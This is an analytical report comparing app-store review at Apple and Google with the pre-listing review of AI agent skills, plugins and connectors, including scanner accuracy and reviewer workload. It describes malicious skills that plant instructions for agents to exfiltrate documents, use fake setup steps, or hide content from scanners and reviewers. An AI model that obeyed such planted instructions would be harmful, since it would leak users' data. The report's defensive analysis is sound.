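| Company contract | $20,000 | $240,000 | –$221,000 | 1,000 |

Only the contract stops this attacker, and it would also stop most honest publishers. This result depends heavily on the share of installations that end in theft, which nobody has measured for a real campaign. If the share were one in a hundred, the campaign would earn $4,000, leaving $3,000 to spend on accounts. The attacker would then make $600 under the identity rule, lose $600 once the fee applied, and make $2,880 under the age rule.

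The table also makes the stronger rules look more effective than they are, because an attacker doesn't need twelve accounts if one can publish hundreds of skills. Two accounts would cost only $600, even with both identity and fee required. For the price of an account to matter, the operator has to limit what a new account can do, for example by capping its installations, as Google caps its free accounts at 20 devices. A cap of 20 would hold the twelve aged accounts to 240 installations and $4,800. The attacker could still reach 1,000 installations with 50 aged accounts, for $500, but would have to run them all without the operator noticing that they resemble each other. If the cap also applied to newly verified publishers, the 50 identities would cost $10,000.

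Honest publishers would also pay the $100 fee. In a marketplace with 3,000 of them, they would pay $300,000 in total, while the fee would add $1,200 to this attacker's costs. The same money would probably do more if it were spent on people who read the submissions.

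## What app review at Apple and Google catches and misses

Apple has reviewed every app since its App Store opened in 2008, and Google reviews apps before they appear on Google Play. Both companies block many apps, but it is harder to tell how many they wrongly let through, because they publish what they blocked and outside researchers find only some of those they missed.

### From submission to appeal

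A developer sends Apple an app with a description and screenshots. Software searches the app for malicious patterns, compares it with existing apps and flags suspicious changes in updates. Human reviewers then use the results. Apple says in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that the software helps reviewers "focus their expertise where it matters most", so some submissions presumably get much less human attention than others. A reviewer who finds a fault rejects the submission under one or more of Apple's guidelines. The developer can then fix the fault and resubmit, as often as necessary, or appeal.

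Before a developer submits an app to Google, automatic checks in the developer's console warn of broken privacy policy links and misuse of permissions. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and checks apps again after publication. Generative AI models help its human reviewers spot malicious patterns. Google also limits the access apps may request, and in 2025 it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

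According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, developers appealed 26,305 app removals and got 423 apps restored (1.6%). They appealed 10,127 account closures and got 499 accounts back (4.9%). Apple says most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. That may be right, but Apple judges appeals against its own decisions, so the low rates are weak evidence that it rarely makes mistakes. EU law also requires Apple to run a complaint system for developers. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to 12 July 2025, which took just under four days each on average. Google gives no appeal figures in its yearly post.

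### What the companies count

Apple's review volume is growing quickly. The 2024 figures below come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* and heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

| Apple's App Store | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 (24.9%) | 2,093,244 (23.0%) |
| Approved after a rejection | 295,109 | 387,087 |
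| Apps removed from the store | 82,509 | 166,899 |

Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, all but 333 of them for fraud, and turned away more than 138,000 people or companies that tried to enrol as developers. Google stopped 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

Apple's fraud announcement presents the two million rejections as action against people distributing malicious software. The technology writer Nick Heer doubted this in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple's App Store for Months* (2026), guessing that the figure covered rejections for any reason. Apple's transparency report shows that he was right. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke the "performance" guidelines, which deal mainly with crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, and only 7% broke the "safety" guidelines. These categories don't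 reliably identify malicious apps, since Apple's ban on hidden features falls under performance and its privacy rules fall under "legal". The fraud announcement also gives a more useful figure of over 22,000 submissions rejected for hidden or undocumented features, about 1% of all rejections.

The removals tell us more about what review misses, because Apple can only remove apps it has already approved. Of the 166,899 apps removed in 2025, Apple removed 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps and 90,608 for fraud. Nearly 59,000 apps had passed review as something ordinary, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were then changed to commit financial fraud. These numbers give a rough minimum for what got through, but some of the removals may not reflect mistakes in review. Apple may remove every app belonging to a developer it bans, including harmless ones, and an app that turned bad later may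 have had nothing in it for a reviewer to find.

Neither company's totals include the number of harmful apps still on the store, so they don't show what share of harmful apps review catches. Suppose two stores each block 1.9 million harmful submissions in a year. If one received 2 million and the other 3.8 million, the first missed 5% and the second missed half, but both would announce the same total.

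Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compares Google's 2025 figures with the 2.36 million apps blocked and 158,000 accounts banned in 2024, and the 2.28 million and 333,000 in 2023. Google credits its identity checks and testing requirements with discouraging bad actors, which is plausible, but the totals would also fall if Google were missing more violations or attackers were doing more with each account.

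### What outside researchers have found on Google Play

The best measurement of what app review misses on Android is seven years old. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) studied 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The owners were customers of a security company who had agreed to share data. The records showed which program had installed each app, so the study could trace an unwanted app to Google Play, another store, a web browser or software that came with the phone. It counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, which covers aggressive advertising as well as malware.

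Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones. Only 0.6% of installations from Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from alternative stores. Play was the safest of the large sources, but it delivered the most unwanted apps because nearly everyone used it. Even small rates add up when people install many apps, and 18% of the devices had at least one unwanted app during the four months, counting all sources.

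The true rate on Play was probably above 0.6%, because the team had antivirus verdicts for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless. They could trace only about a quarter of the installations with confidence. That quarter may have included too many suspicious apps, but the results hardly changed when the team repeated the comparison on all installations.

More recent reports from security companies count malicious apps but give no rate. Zscaler (2025) found 239 on Google Play, with over 42 million installations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malware-Laden Apps Downloaded 42 Million Times From Google Play* says the company analyzed more than 20 million requests sent by mobile devices between June 2024 and May 2025. Malwarebytes' *224 malicious apps removed from the Google Play Store* (2025) describes a campaign, found by the Satori Threat Intelligence and Research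 team, whose apps generated up to 2.3 billion ad requests a day, so that advertisers paid for views that never happened. Bitdefender's *Hundreds of Malicious Google Play-Hosted Apps Bypassed Android 13 Security With Ease* describes apps that hid their icons, covered the screen with ads and sent users to phishing sites. The attackers had altered some of these apps after Google approved them.

McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) reports the largest number of apps, more than 1,900. According to Boero's *Faux Netflix, faux Roblox, faux Siri, des centaines d'applis pièges repérées* (2026), they imitated brands such as Netflix and Roblox, and Google has removed the ones on its store.

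| Source | Published | Apps | Reach | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 2025 | 331 | Over 60 million downloads | Intrusive advertising, phishing |
| Malwarebytes | September 2025 | 224 | Over 38 million downloads | Fraud against advertisers |
| Zscaler | November 2025 | 239 | Over 42 million installations | Various malware |
| McAfee | October 2026 | Over 1,900, mostly on Google Play | Over 500,000 devices | Adware, fraudulent subscriptions |

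The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some apps twice. All four companies sell security products, and each count covers only what its researchers were looking for. Still, the first three counts average roughly 170,000 to 180,000 downloads per app. An attacker who gets past review at a big store gains access to its audience, which is one reason a few hundred misses among millions of apps can matter.

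The store's own features can make that audience larger. Gangwar's *Yikes* (2026) reports that a fake Chrome browser reached over 100,000 downloads on Google Play after its developer paid for the top place in searches for "Chrome". Poland Insight's *Millions of Android Users Exposed to New Adware Campaign* (2026) reports that an app in the GhostAd campaign, which flooded phones with advertisements, reached second place among free tools.

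User complaints do not always lead to the removal of apps that reviewers miss. In the GhostAd case, users soon wrote reviews describing constant pop-ups and disappearing icons. But heise online's *Millions of Downloads* reports that the apps had been available since early October and that five were still there when the security company Check Point began investigating. Google's Early Access programme, meant for unfinished apps, switches off public ratings. Stahie (2026), in *Google Play's Early Access program may be exploited by potentially deceptive apps*, found thousands of suspicious apps there among those installed by Bitdefender's users, including fake casinos and copies of well-known games. Bitdefender has not confirmed that each one is deceptive. Google told Bitdefender that it was investigating.

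### Harmful apps in Apple's stores

Reported cases on the iPhone are rarer. Sophos' *Fraudulent CryptoRom Trading Apps Sneak into Apple and Google App Stores* (2023) describes two fake trading apps that got past Apple's checks, though the company's researchers say malware generally has a hard time doing so. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported finding screenshot-reading malware in the App Store, the first known case of its kind there, according to MacRumors (2025).

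Popularity has not been a reliable sign of safety either. The Hacker News' *No.1 Adware Removal Tool On Apple App Store Caught Spying* (2018) describes how Adware Doctor, the Mac App Store's best-selling paid utility, sent its users' browsing history to a server in China. Apple had not acted a month after a researcher warned it. A critic quoted by Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, complained in 2026 that fake reviews were still pushing scams and clones up the charts, but gave an impression rather than a count.

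MySupport, an app that offered Italian iPhone users tests of their phone signal and internet speed, was on the App Store from April 2026 until 7 October, when Apple removed it after a report from the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno. The group found that the app contained spyware, which it named UltraMob. *Spyware Posed as a Network Test App* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group traced the spyware to an Italian surveillance company that sells to government clients.

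*UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026) describes how the app gave an ordinary reason for each permission. It got access to the microphone through an "audio test" in which the user repeated spoken numbers, and to contacts and photos through features for deleting duplicates. The spyware started only after the user entered a code for a "Pro" version and ran a separate sequence of automated commands. A reviewer without the code would have seen a working network utility. The researchers found no victims, so the case is evidence of a gap in review, not of widespread harm.

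Heer points out that outsiders have no way to tell how unusual this was. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, thinks there are many more such apps, since the people who find them have probably not searched much of the store. That is reasonable, but researchers often follow a lead, such as a phishing page, so one find is a poor basis for an estimate. Apple also does not let one iPhone app inspect others, so a security company can't collect from ordinary iPhones the kind of records Kotzias and colleagues used. Fewer reported cases on iPhones may therefore mean better review, less visibility or both.

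Ecologists use a method for counting animals that could also estimate how many harmful apps a store contains. Suppose one team finds 100 harmful apps and a second team, searching independently, finds 80, of which 20 are on the first team's list. The second team then seems to catch about a fifth of all harmful apps, so its 80 finds suggest a total of about 400. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases, but it would still be more useful than a list of scandals.

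### How long a reviewer has

Apple doesn't give its number of app reviewers in its transparency report or its fraud announcement, so any estimate of review time per submission has to assume one. If each reviewer works full time, about 2,000 hours a year, 1,000 reviewers would have about 13 minutes for each of 2025's 9.1 million submissions, and 500 would have under seven. Both figures are generous because they leave no time for training, meetings or appeals.

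In 13 minutes a reviewer can open the app, sign in, try the main screens, compare them with the description, look at the permission requests and payment page, and read any warnings from the automated analysis. That is enough time to catch a crash, a copied logo or a calculator that requests the user's contacts, but not to read the code of a typical app or wait for behaviour that begins a month later. The reviewers in the December 2025 study of agent skills spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, and skills are much smaller than most apps. Spending that long on every Apple submission would take roughly 1,140 to 2,280 full-time reviewers.

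An average also doesn't show how Apple divides the time among submissions. If software classified four-fifths of submissions as routine and 1,000 reviewers spent two minutes on each of those, they would have almost an hour for each of the others. This is a sensible use of reviewers, but it depends on the software classifying submissions correctly, which is difficult because attackers try to make theirs look routine.

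App submissions to Apple rose 17% in a year, which Apple attributes to AI development tools. A review team of constant size would have had about 15% less time for each submission. Apple says its process has scaled without difficulty. The slightly lower rejection rate is consistent with that, but it could also mean that reviewers are missing more violations.

### Is it the review or the sandbox?

Apple and Google say that review makes their stores much safer. Critics reply that most of the protection comes from the phone's operating system, which keeps each app in a sandbox and makes it ask for permissions. They say review adds little security and serves the companies' commercial interests. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, made a similar argument after it sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store's rules.

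Apple's figures give some support to the view that app review serves its commercial interests. About 14% of the submissions Apple rejected in 2025 broke its "business" guidelines, which include the rules on when an app must use Apple's payment system and so pay Apple a commission. But the same guidelines let reviewers reject apps that trick people into expensive subscriptions, and the published figures don't separate the two kinds of rejection. A rule that earns Apple money may also protect users.

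UltraMob partly supports each side. Review failed to stop it, and the sandbox limited what it could do. The spyware needed the user to grant each permission, and it could reach WhatsApp data only by exploiting a sandbox flaw, which a system update now blocks. But review had probably forced the makers to hide the spyware behind a code and several manual steps, which would have made it harder to use on many people. TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that on Android they avoided Google Play and sent victims to phishing sites to download the app directly. They may have expected Google's review to stop them, or found the direct route easier.

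Review mainly reduces the number of harmful apps that people install, while the sandbox mainly reduces the damage each one does. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the two as rivals. Total harm depends on the number of harmful installs multiplied by the damage from each, so either review or the sandbox can make a large difference even when the other is good. Review can also limit damage, as when Google's reviewers refuse an app a permission it doesn't need.

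Comparing stores on the same operating system helps isolate the effect of review, because every app runs in the same sandbox. Android's sandbox therefore can't explain the gap between 0.6% and 3.2% in the Kotzias study. Differences in who uses each store still could, since attackers may prefer a lax store and cautious users may stay with Play. Two alternative stores, Amazon's and Vivo's, were almost as safe as Play, which suggests that companies other than Google can screen strictly, although the stores' audiences could also explain part of that result.

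A better comparison may be possible in the European Union, where iPhone users have been able to install apps from other marketplaces since 2024. Apple puts those apps through a narrower check than full App Store review. If an independent team examined random samples from the App Store and the other marketplaces, and found similar rates of malware after adjusting for the kinds of app in each, full review would be hard to defend on security grounds alone.

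Researchers could test reviewers directly by submitting apps with known harmful behaviour, made safe for the purpose, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Independent laboratories do something similar with antivirus software. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* tests nine Android security apps, including Google's own scanner, for both malware protection and false alarms. The laboratory can measure both because it knows beforehand which apps are harmful. A store could also give a random sample of approved apps a second, much longer review. To measure the sandbox, researchers would need to record what harmful apps took from real phones, and whether they got it by permission or by breaking the sandbox.

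### What carries over to agent tools

Marketplaces for agent tools can copy this division of labour, with software sorting submissions and people examining the doubtful ones, but they should expect to miss the same things. A skill can wait for a particular request before it does anything harmful, as MySupport waited for its code. A publisher can also change a tool after approval, which Apple's 59,000 cases show is a routine tactic. Operators can easily avoid one of Google's mistakes by not selling the top search result for a well-known brand to an unrelated publisher.

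Most agent skills are short and written in plain language, so a reviewer can often read the whole thing, whereas app reviewers usually work with a compiled program. But a skill's behavior is harder to check than an app's. A reviewer can see most of what a calculator app does by tapping through its screens. A skill has no screens, and its effect depends on the user's request and on the model that reads it.

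The biggest difference between phone apps and agent tools is the sandbox. MySupport had to ask for the microphone, but a skill installed in an agent with broad access to a laptop may find files, passwords and a network connection already available, so each harmful tool that review misses can do much more damage. If, to use invented figures, an app store catches 90% of harmful apps and the phone prevents 80% of the damage the others would do, 2% of the potential damage remains. A marketplace whose tools run without a sandbox would have to catch 98% of harmful submissions to do as well. No published evidence shows that Apple or Google catches that many, so an agent vendor would probably reduce harm faster by isolating tools than a marketplace operator could by hiring reviewers.

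## Reviewing skills, plugins and tool servers before listing

Before listing a tool, a marketplace operator can review it in up to seven stages, which are package validation, a malware scan, static rules, language model review, a sandbox run, human testing, and a decision with reasons. The automated stages cost little per submission, so an operator can run them on every tool and reserve human reviewers for a smaller group. Choosing that group is difficult because the automated checks miss many doubtful tools and flag a great many harmless ones.

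### From upload to decision

Suppose someone submits the PDF skill with one extra instruction for the agent to send a copy of each document to an outside address "for archiving".

Package validation checks that a submission is complete and in the right format. OpenAI, for example, rejects a package that leaves out required fields or puts the password for the publisher's application in a configuration file. It also bars plugins with hooks from its public directory, so a publisher who needs hooks has to ask users to install the plugin manually. A ban on a whole feature is easy to enforce because software can apply it without judging the publisher's intentions. The PDF skill passes because it has the right files and no hooks.

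A malware scan compares the files with known threats. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines with databases of suspicious web addresses. This works well for known malware, but most skills contain little for an antivirus engine to examine. Only about 10% of the skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* included code files. The scan would catch the PDF skill only if the outside address already had a bad reputation.

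Static rules search the text and code for warning signs, and they can find most of what they look for. The scanner in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 90.9% of the 186 risks that experts had planted in 29 skills, although it also over-reported minor problems. Real skills produce many more false alarms, because honest developers also write about passwords and network access. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two scanners on 1,500 harmless skills, each at its best threshold. ClawVet still flagged 50.4% of them and SkillScanner flagged 17.4%. The paper was promoting a rival detector, but its explanation for the false alarms is plausible. A rule could easily flag the outside address in the PDF skill. But *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found signs of network access in 57% of readable ClawHub skills, so the PDF skill would be one alarm among tens of thousands.

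A language model can check whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. VirusTotal has the model Gemini 3 Flash read SKILL.md and the files it refers to, then summarise what the skill does, regardless of what its author claims. By early February, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,000 OpenClaw skills this way and found malicious traits in hundreds. This stage has the best chance of catching the PDF skill, since summarising a document doesn't require sending it anywhere. The author could make the skill harder to catch by advertising it as a summariser with cloud backup.

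The quality of this reading varies a lot with the model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran one detector, AI-Infra-Guard, with three different models. On one dataset it caught 73% of the malicious skills with Qwen3.6, 47% with GPT-5.4 and under 10% with DeepSeek-V4. On the other datasets all three models caught between 79% and 97%, so an operator that tested only on those would not have noticed the problem. Verdicts can also change between runs. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, they got the same verdict 84% of the time, and most of the changes were in skills close to the threshold.

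In a sandbox run, an agent uses the skill on an isolated, monitored machine. Pandey and colleagues did this for all but three of their 6,309 listings, without first filtering for suspicious ones. The sandbox runs flagged 44 skills as threats and reading the files flagged 303, but only 11 skills were flagged both ways. One reason for the small overlap is that a single session uses only a small part of what a skill can do. Half the skills could run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded only 518 (8%) doing so. Some skills contained a setup script that would have permanently changed the agent's settings, but the agent never ran it because none of the skill's other files mentioned it.

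The sandbox would record the PDF skill's extra transfer if the test included a PDF and the agent obeyed the instruction. A person or program would then have to recognise the transfer as suspicious, and the logs don't always make this easy. For a long time, analysts who wrote detection rules for VirusTotal's sandbox reports could search for the programs that had run, but not for which program had started which. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) announces that they can now search for this link, which it describes as the whole point of many detections.

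A human tester is better at judging whether a tool does what it promises and whether users would understand what they are agreeing to. But a tester who asked the PDF skill for a summary would get a good one, and might not think to check where else the skill had sent the document.

The operator must then list the tool, list it with a warning, return it for changes or reject it. Giving a reason matters because very different problems can lead to the same label. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which ClawHub rated suspicious because it had poorly disclosed channels for sending commands. Its author could fix that by documenting the channels and restricting who can use them. Another skill, rated malicious, openly promoted ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It did not attack the person installing it,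 but disclosure would not make it acceptable. Attackers can also use a detailed reason to learn what to change before resubmitting, so an operator could reasonably explain policy problems in full and say less about how it detected malware.

Users also need to know what a review involved. Xiong and Zhang recommend showing which version the operator reviewed, when, and whether the result came from a metadata check, an automated scan or a person.

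### How harmful tools get through

VirusTotal and ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, were already screening new skills when Unit 42 found five harmful ones. Two of the five repeated the ClawHavoc trick of a false setup requirement, and in mid-May ClawHub's audit gave one a Pass and the other no verdict. Koi had described the same pattern in over 300 skills more than three months earlier, so the failure is hard to blame on a new technique.

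A third skill got through because its padded file was too large for the scanners. An operator can close this gap by holding any submission that a scanner could not read in full. Xiong and Zhang similarly advise operators to queue unreadable items separately and not count them as clean. This would delay some honest publishers with large files, but they could usually make the files smaller. Other malicious publishers put the harmful part where a reviewer will not see it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), a follow-up to its analysis of 35,878 skills, is about this kind of evasion.

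The last two skills contained no malware for an antivirus engine to detect. One gave financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token before everyone else and profit when the price rose. To catch such skills, a marketplace needs rules on undisclosed commissions and financial schemes, and reviewers who can recognise them.

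Reviewing tools one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. A harmless-looking skill can instruct the agent to download a second, malicious one, so Etteib and colleagues argue that even a skill openly labelled as malware should be flagged. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for risky combinations among 2,500 ClawHub skills. A catalogue of 65,000 skills has about two billion possible pairs, far too many to test, so the study reduced each skill to a set of capabilities and looked for dangerous links between them, such as one skill passing untrusted text to another that runs commands.

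Over 90% of the most popular skills failed the SkillProbe audit, so a marketplace could not use such a strict standard as a condition of listing. Most of the failures probably reflect broad access or careless design, since few popular skills are likely to be hostile. The agent vendor can deal with combinations of tools better than the marketplace can, because it can see which tools a user has installed.

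### First listing at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. Anthropic may then escalate a listing to Verified review, where reviewers test each function the server offers. Publishers don't apply for this review. An automated process picks the connectors, favouring those that seem highly useful to Claude users.

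The same criteria apply under both labels. Each function must work when called correctly. Its description must match what it does and must not tell Claude how to behave. A function that can both read and change data fails, so the publisher has to split it in two. Connectors that transfer money are not allowed.

Publishers must also mark functions as read-only or destructive where applicable, and Claude can use these marks to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a publisher marks a function that deletes files as read-only, Claude might run it without asking. A tester who called the function would probably notice the wrong mark. An automated scan may have to rely on only the function's name and description, though these will often reveal that it deletes files.

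It is reasonable to choose connectors for human review by usefulness if the useful ones are also the most widely installed, because a mistake there would affect the most people. But under this rule, a human may never review an obscure connector with suspicious features. An operator could reserve some reviewer time for useful connectors and some for suspicious ones. Connectors run the same way under either label, so the Verified review gives no extra protection to users who ignore the labels.

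OpenAI reviews plugins before publishing them. After the package passes validation, automated checks examine its metadata, its skills and the functions its server offers. Skill scans must finish successfully before the publisher can submit, but publishers may send some other findings to the review team. A plugin with an MCP server also needs a demonstration video, a test account if users have to sign in, and exactly eight test cases, with five positive cases in which the plugin should act and three negative cases in which it should not. In OpenAI's sample submission, for a plugin that searches notes, the positive cases include finding notes about a product launch, and the negative cases include requests to transfer $100 and to delete every note. If reviewers reject a plugin, OpenAI emails the reason and the publisher can appeal by replying.

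Writing the negative cases makes the publisher think about what the plugin should refuse, which helps catch careless design. The cases are much weaker against a dishonest publisher, who writes all eight test cases and knows what the reviewer is likely to type. Reviewers would learn more from a few requests of their own. Plugins that contain only skills need no test cases or video, even though most documented attacks on agent marketplaces have used skills. The exemption makes some sense because a reviewer can read a skill's files but not a remote server's code, but it leaves those plugins more dependent on the scans.

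OpenAI's approach delays every publisher and needs more staff as submissions grow. Anthropic's approach admits most connectors quickly and relies more on its scanner. Neither company's review guide gives rejection or error rates, so outsiders can't tell which approach keeps out more harmful tools. There is better evidence on ClawHub because researchers have examined its scanners' results.

### Three scanners, three different lists

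ClawHub scans its skills with VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model to assess each skill's instructions and the access it requests. ClawScan, which is mostly an OpenAI model, then gives a verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the publisher. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the results for the 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May 2026.

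At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total, and all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75% and the static rules flagged 6.57%. The overlap between any two scanners was barely higher than chance.

Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they look at different things. VirusTotal seems to find malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector finds instructions that ask for too much access. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 14. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which examined skills for software engineering, partly supports this explanation. When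 the researchers read skills that only SkillSpector had flagged, they often found overly broad instructions or unclear permissions. But the two scanners agreed more often in that study, jointly flagging 19.6% of the skills.

ClawScan's verdicts are not independent evidence because it receives the scanners' results before it classifies a skill. Its 206 malicious verdicts include 50 skills that no scanner had flagged. Xiong and Zhang argue that low overlap between the scanners' flags can't by itself show that the scanners complement each other, because two bad scanners making unrelated mistakes would also rarely agree. People have to examine the skills themselves to tell which explanation is right.

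The disagreement also makes it hard to turn the scanners' results into a rule for choosing which skills to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing every skill with at least one flag would take over 5,900 hours. Reviewing only those with three flags would take 78 hours, but it would cover at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them.

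### The 180-skill human audit

Xiong and Zhang supplied the missing human judgement, though on a small scale. They collected all 65,175 skills on ClawHub on 22 June 2026. Of these, 61,990 had a clear result from all three scanners (VirusTotal, a static scanner and a scanner based on a language model), and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them. To be sure they were reading the same files the scanners had checked, the researchers kept only skills whose latest version exactly matched a copy in an archive from March, which left 276.

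At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these 276 skills, and none had flagged the other 154. The researchers drew 80 skills from the first group and 100 from the second, covering every combination of flags. Two people, with seven and five years of experience in software security, labelled all 180 skills independently without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills should be flagged and 111 should pass. To calculate the error rates, the team weighted the skills so that the sample represented all 276.

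| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Sensitivity is the share of skills flagged by the reviewers that the scanner also flagged, and specificity is the share of the other skills that it passed. The language model had the highest sensitivity but raised more false alarms than static analysis. The reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

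Reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, and the concern could be about privacy, money or reliability, so this does not mean that a quarter of the apparently clean skills on ClawHub are malicious. The scanners' own labels are similarly broad, and the language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. The 276 skills are also an unusual group, because their publishers had not changed them since March and the pool leaves out everything published after that, which is about half of the marketplace. The audit is good evidence that the scanners disagree with careful human readers, but a weak basis for predicting how many attacks the scanners would miss.

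### When harmful tools are rare

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if few of the tools it checks are harmful. If 1% of the 65,175 listings were harmful and the language-model scanner performed as it did in the audit, it would catch 398 of about 652 harmful tools and miss 254. It would also flag 12,079 of the 64,523 harmless tools (18.72%). Only 398 of its 12,477 flags would be correct, a precision of about 3%.

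In the audit, the same scanner's precision was 67%, because the reviewers had flagged about 39% of the pool. Precision is lower in the example because there are far more harmless tools to flag by mistake, not because the scanner is worse.

At ten minutes each, checking the flags would take about 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. The reviewer would clear about 30 harmless tools for every harmful one and might well become careless. Ten minutes is also optimistic, since reviewers in the December 2025 study took 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that speed, the work would take 3,100 to 6,200 hours.

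The first year's average would also understate the staff needed at busy times. Of the listings on ClawHub in June, 26,229 were added in March. If the scanner had flagged the same share of those, the reviewers would have had about 5,000 flags to check that month, enough work for five people. By May, new listings had fallen to a fraction of that number. An operator would need reviewers it could call on at short notice, or would have to keep flagged tools unlisted while they wait in a queue.

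Other scanners strike a different balance between missed attacks and time wasted on false alarms. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports much better results for its own scanner, which caught 91% of the malicious skills in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. The table applies each scanner's rates to the same 65,175 listings, assuming that 1% are harmful and each flag takes ten minutes to review.

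| Scanner | Harmful tools caught | Harmful tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, from the audit | 398 | 254 | 12,079 | 3.2% | 2,080 hours |
| Static analysis, from the audit | 141 | 511 | 2,981 | 4.5% | 520 hours |
| VirusTotal, from the audit | 164 | 488 | 9,975 | 1.6% | 1,690 hours |
| *Scan Before You Install*, from its benchmark | 593 | 59 | 774 | 43% | 230 hours |

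A small team could manage review with the benchmark scanner if it performed as well on a real marketplace, but that is uncertain. On a different benchmark its false-alarm rate was 7.06%, and at that rate it would flag over 4,500 harmless tools instead of 774. Benchmarks also contain attacks that researchers already know about, and some of their labels are wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* traced 65 apparent misses, counted across eight ways of running the detectors, to six mislabelled skills.

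The 1% is also an assumption. The large studies confirmed a rate closer to 0.16%, at which the language-model scanner's precision would fall to about 0.5%, or roughly one correct flag in 190. The audit's rates could be too high or too low for real attacks, because obvious credential theft is easier to spot than a vague privacy concern, but a skilled attacker tests a skill against scanners before publishing it.

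In the main example, one in 31 of the tools the scanner flags is harmful, compared with about one in 200 of those it passes. That difference is only enough to decide which tools people read first. An operator that automatically rejected every flagged tool would turn away almost a fifth of its honest publishers and still list 254 harmful tools.

### Reviewing what a tool could do

A reviewer can ask how much damage a tool could do and whether its purpose justifies that much access, rather than guess its author's intentions. Pandey and colleagues built their study around this distinction. They rated 1,621 of the 6,309 listings as highly or critically exposed, meaning that the skill's access could do serious damage if something went wrong. Only 315 of those had a malicious or suspicious verdict. A review that looked only for hostile authors would have had no reason to question the other 1,306.

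The team read 140 of the supposedly harmless listings in full and found no missed threats. With a sample of that size, up to about 2.1% of those listings, or around 125, could still be threats. By comparison, 338 listings had a malicious or suspicious verdict. Metano Labs, the company that built and runs the scanner, employs three of the five researchers. Nobody outside the team has tested its results.

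A reviewer can't rely on authors to describe their skills' access. Few listings use the `allowed-tools` field, and only 22% of the declarations in those that do matched what the skill could do. Of these declarations, 59% left something out, 39% included something the skill did not appear to need, and some did both. On ClawHub 88% of the declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords and keys.

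These omissions are often innocent, because the field grants approval in advance and does not restrict access. If an author leaves out shell commands, the skill can still run them after a prompt. Declaring too much is more dangerous, because it removes prompts for functions the skill doesn't need. Reviewers should therefore treat a long list as a warning sign, but they shouldn't assume a skill is safe because its list is short.

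The marketplace could work out each skill's access itself. Pandey and colleagues propose that an independent assessor profile each skill from its files and tie the profile to the exact version examined. Reviewers could then concentrate on dangerous combinations. In the study, 397 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network. By another measure, 628 skills combined access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta" because an attacker who controls the untrusted text can use the skill to steal the data. Reading all 628 at ten minutes each would take about 105 hours. If the same share of ClawHub's listings had all three features, reading them would take about 1,080 hours, roughly half as long as checking the scanner's flags in the 1% example.

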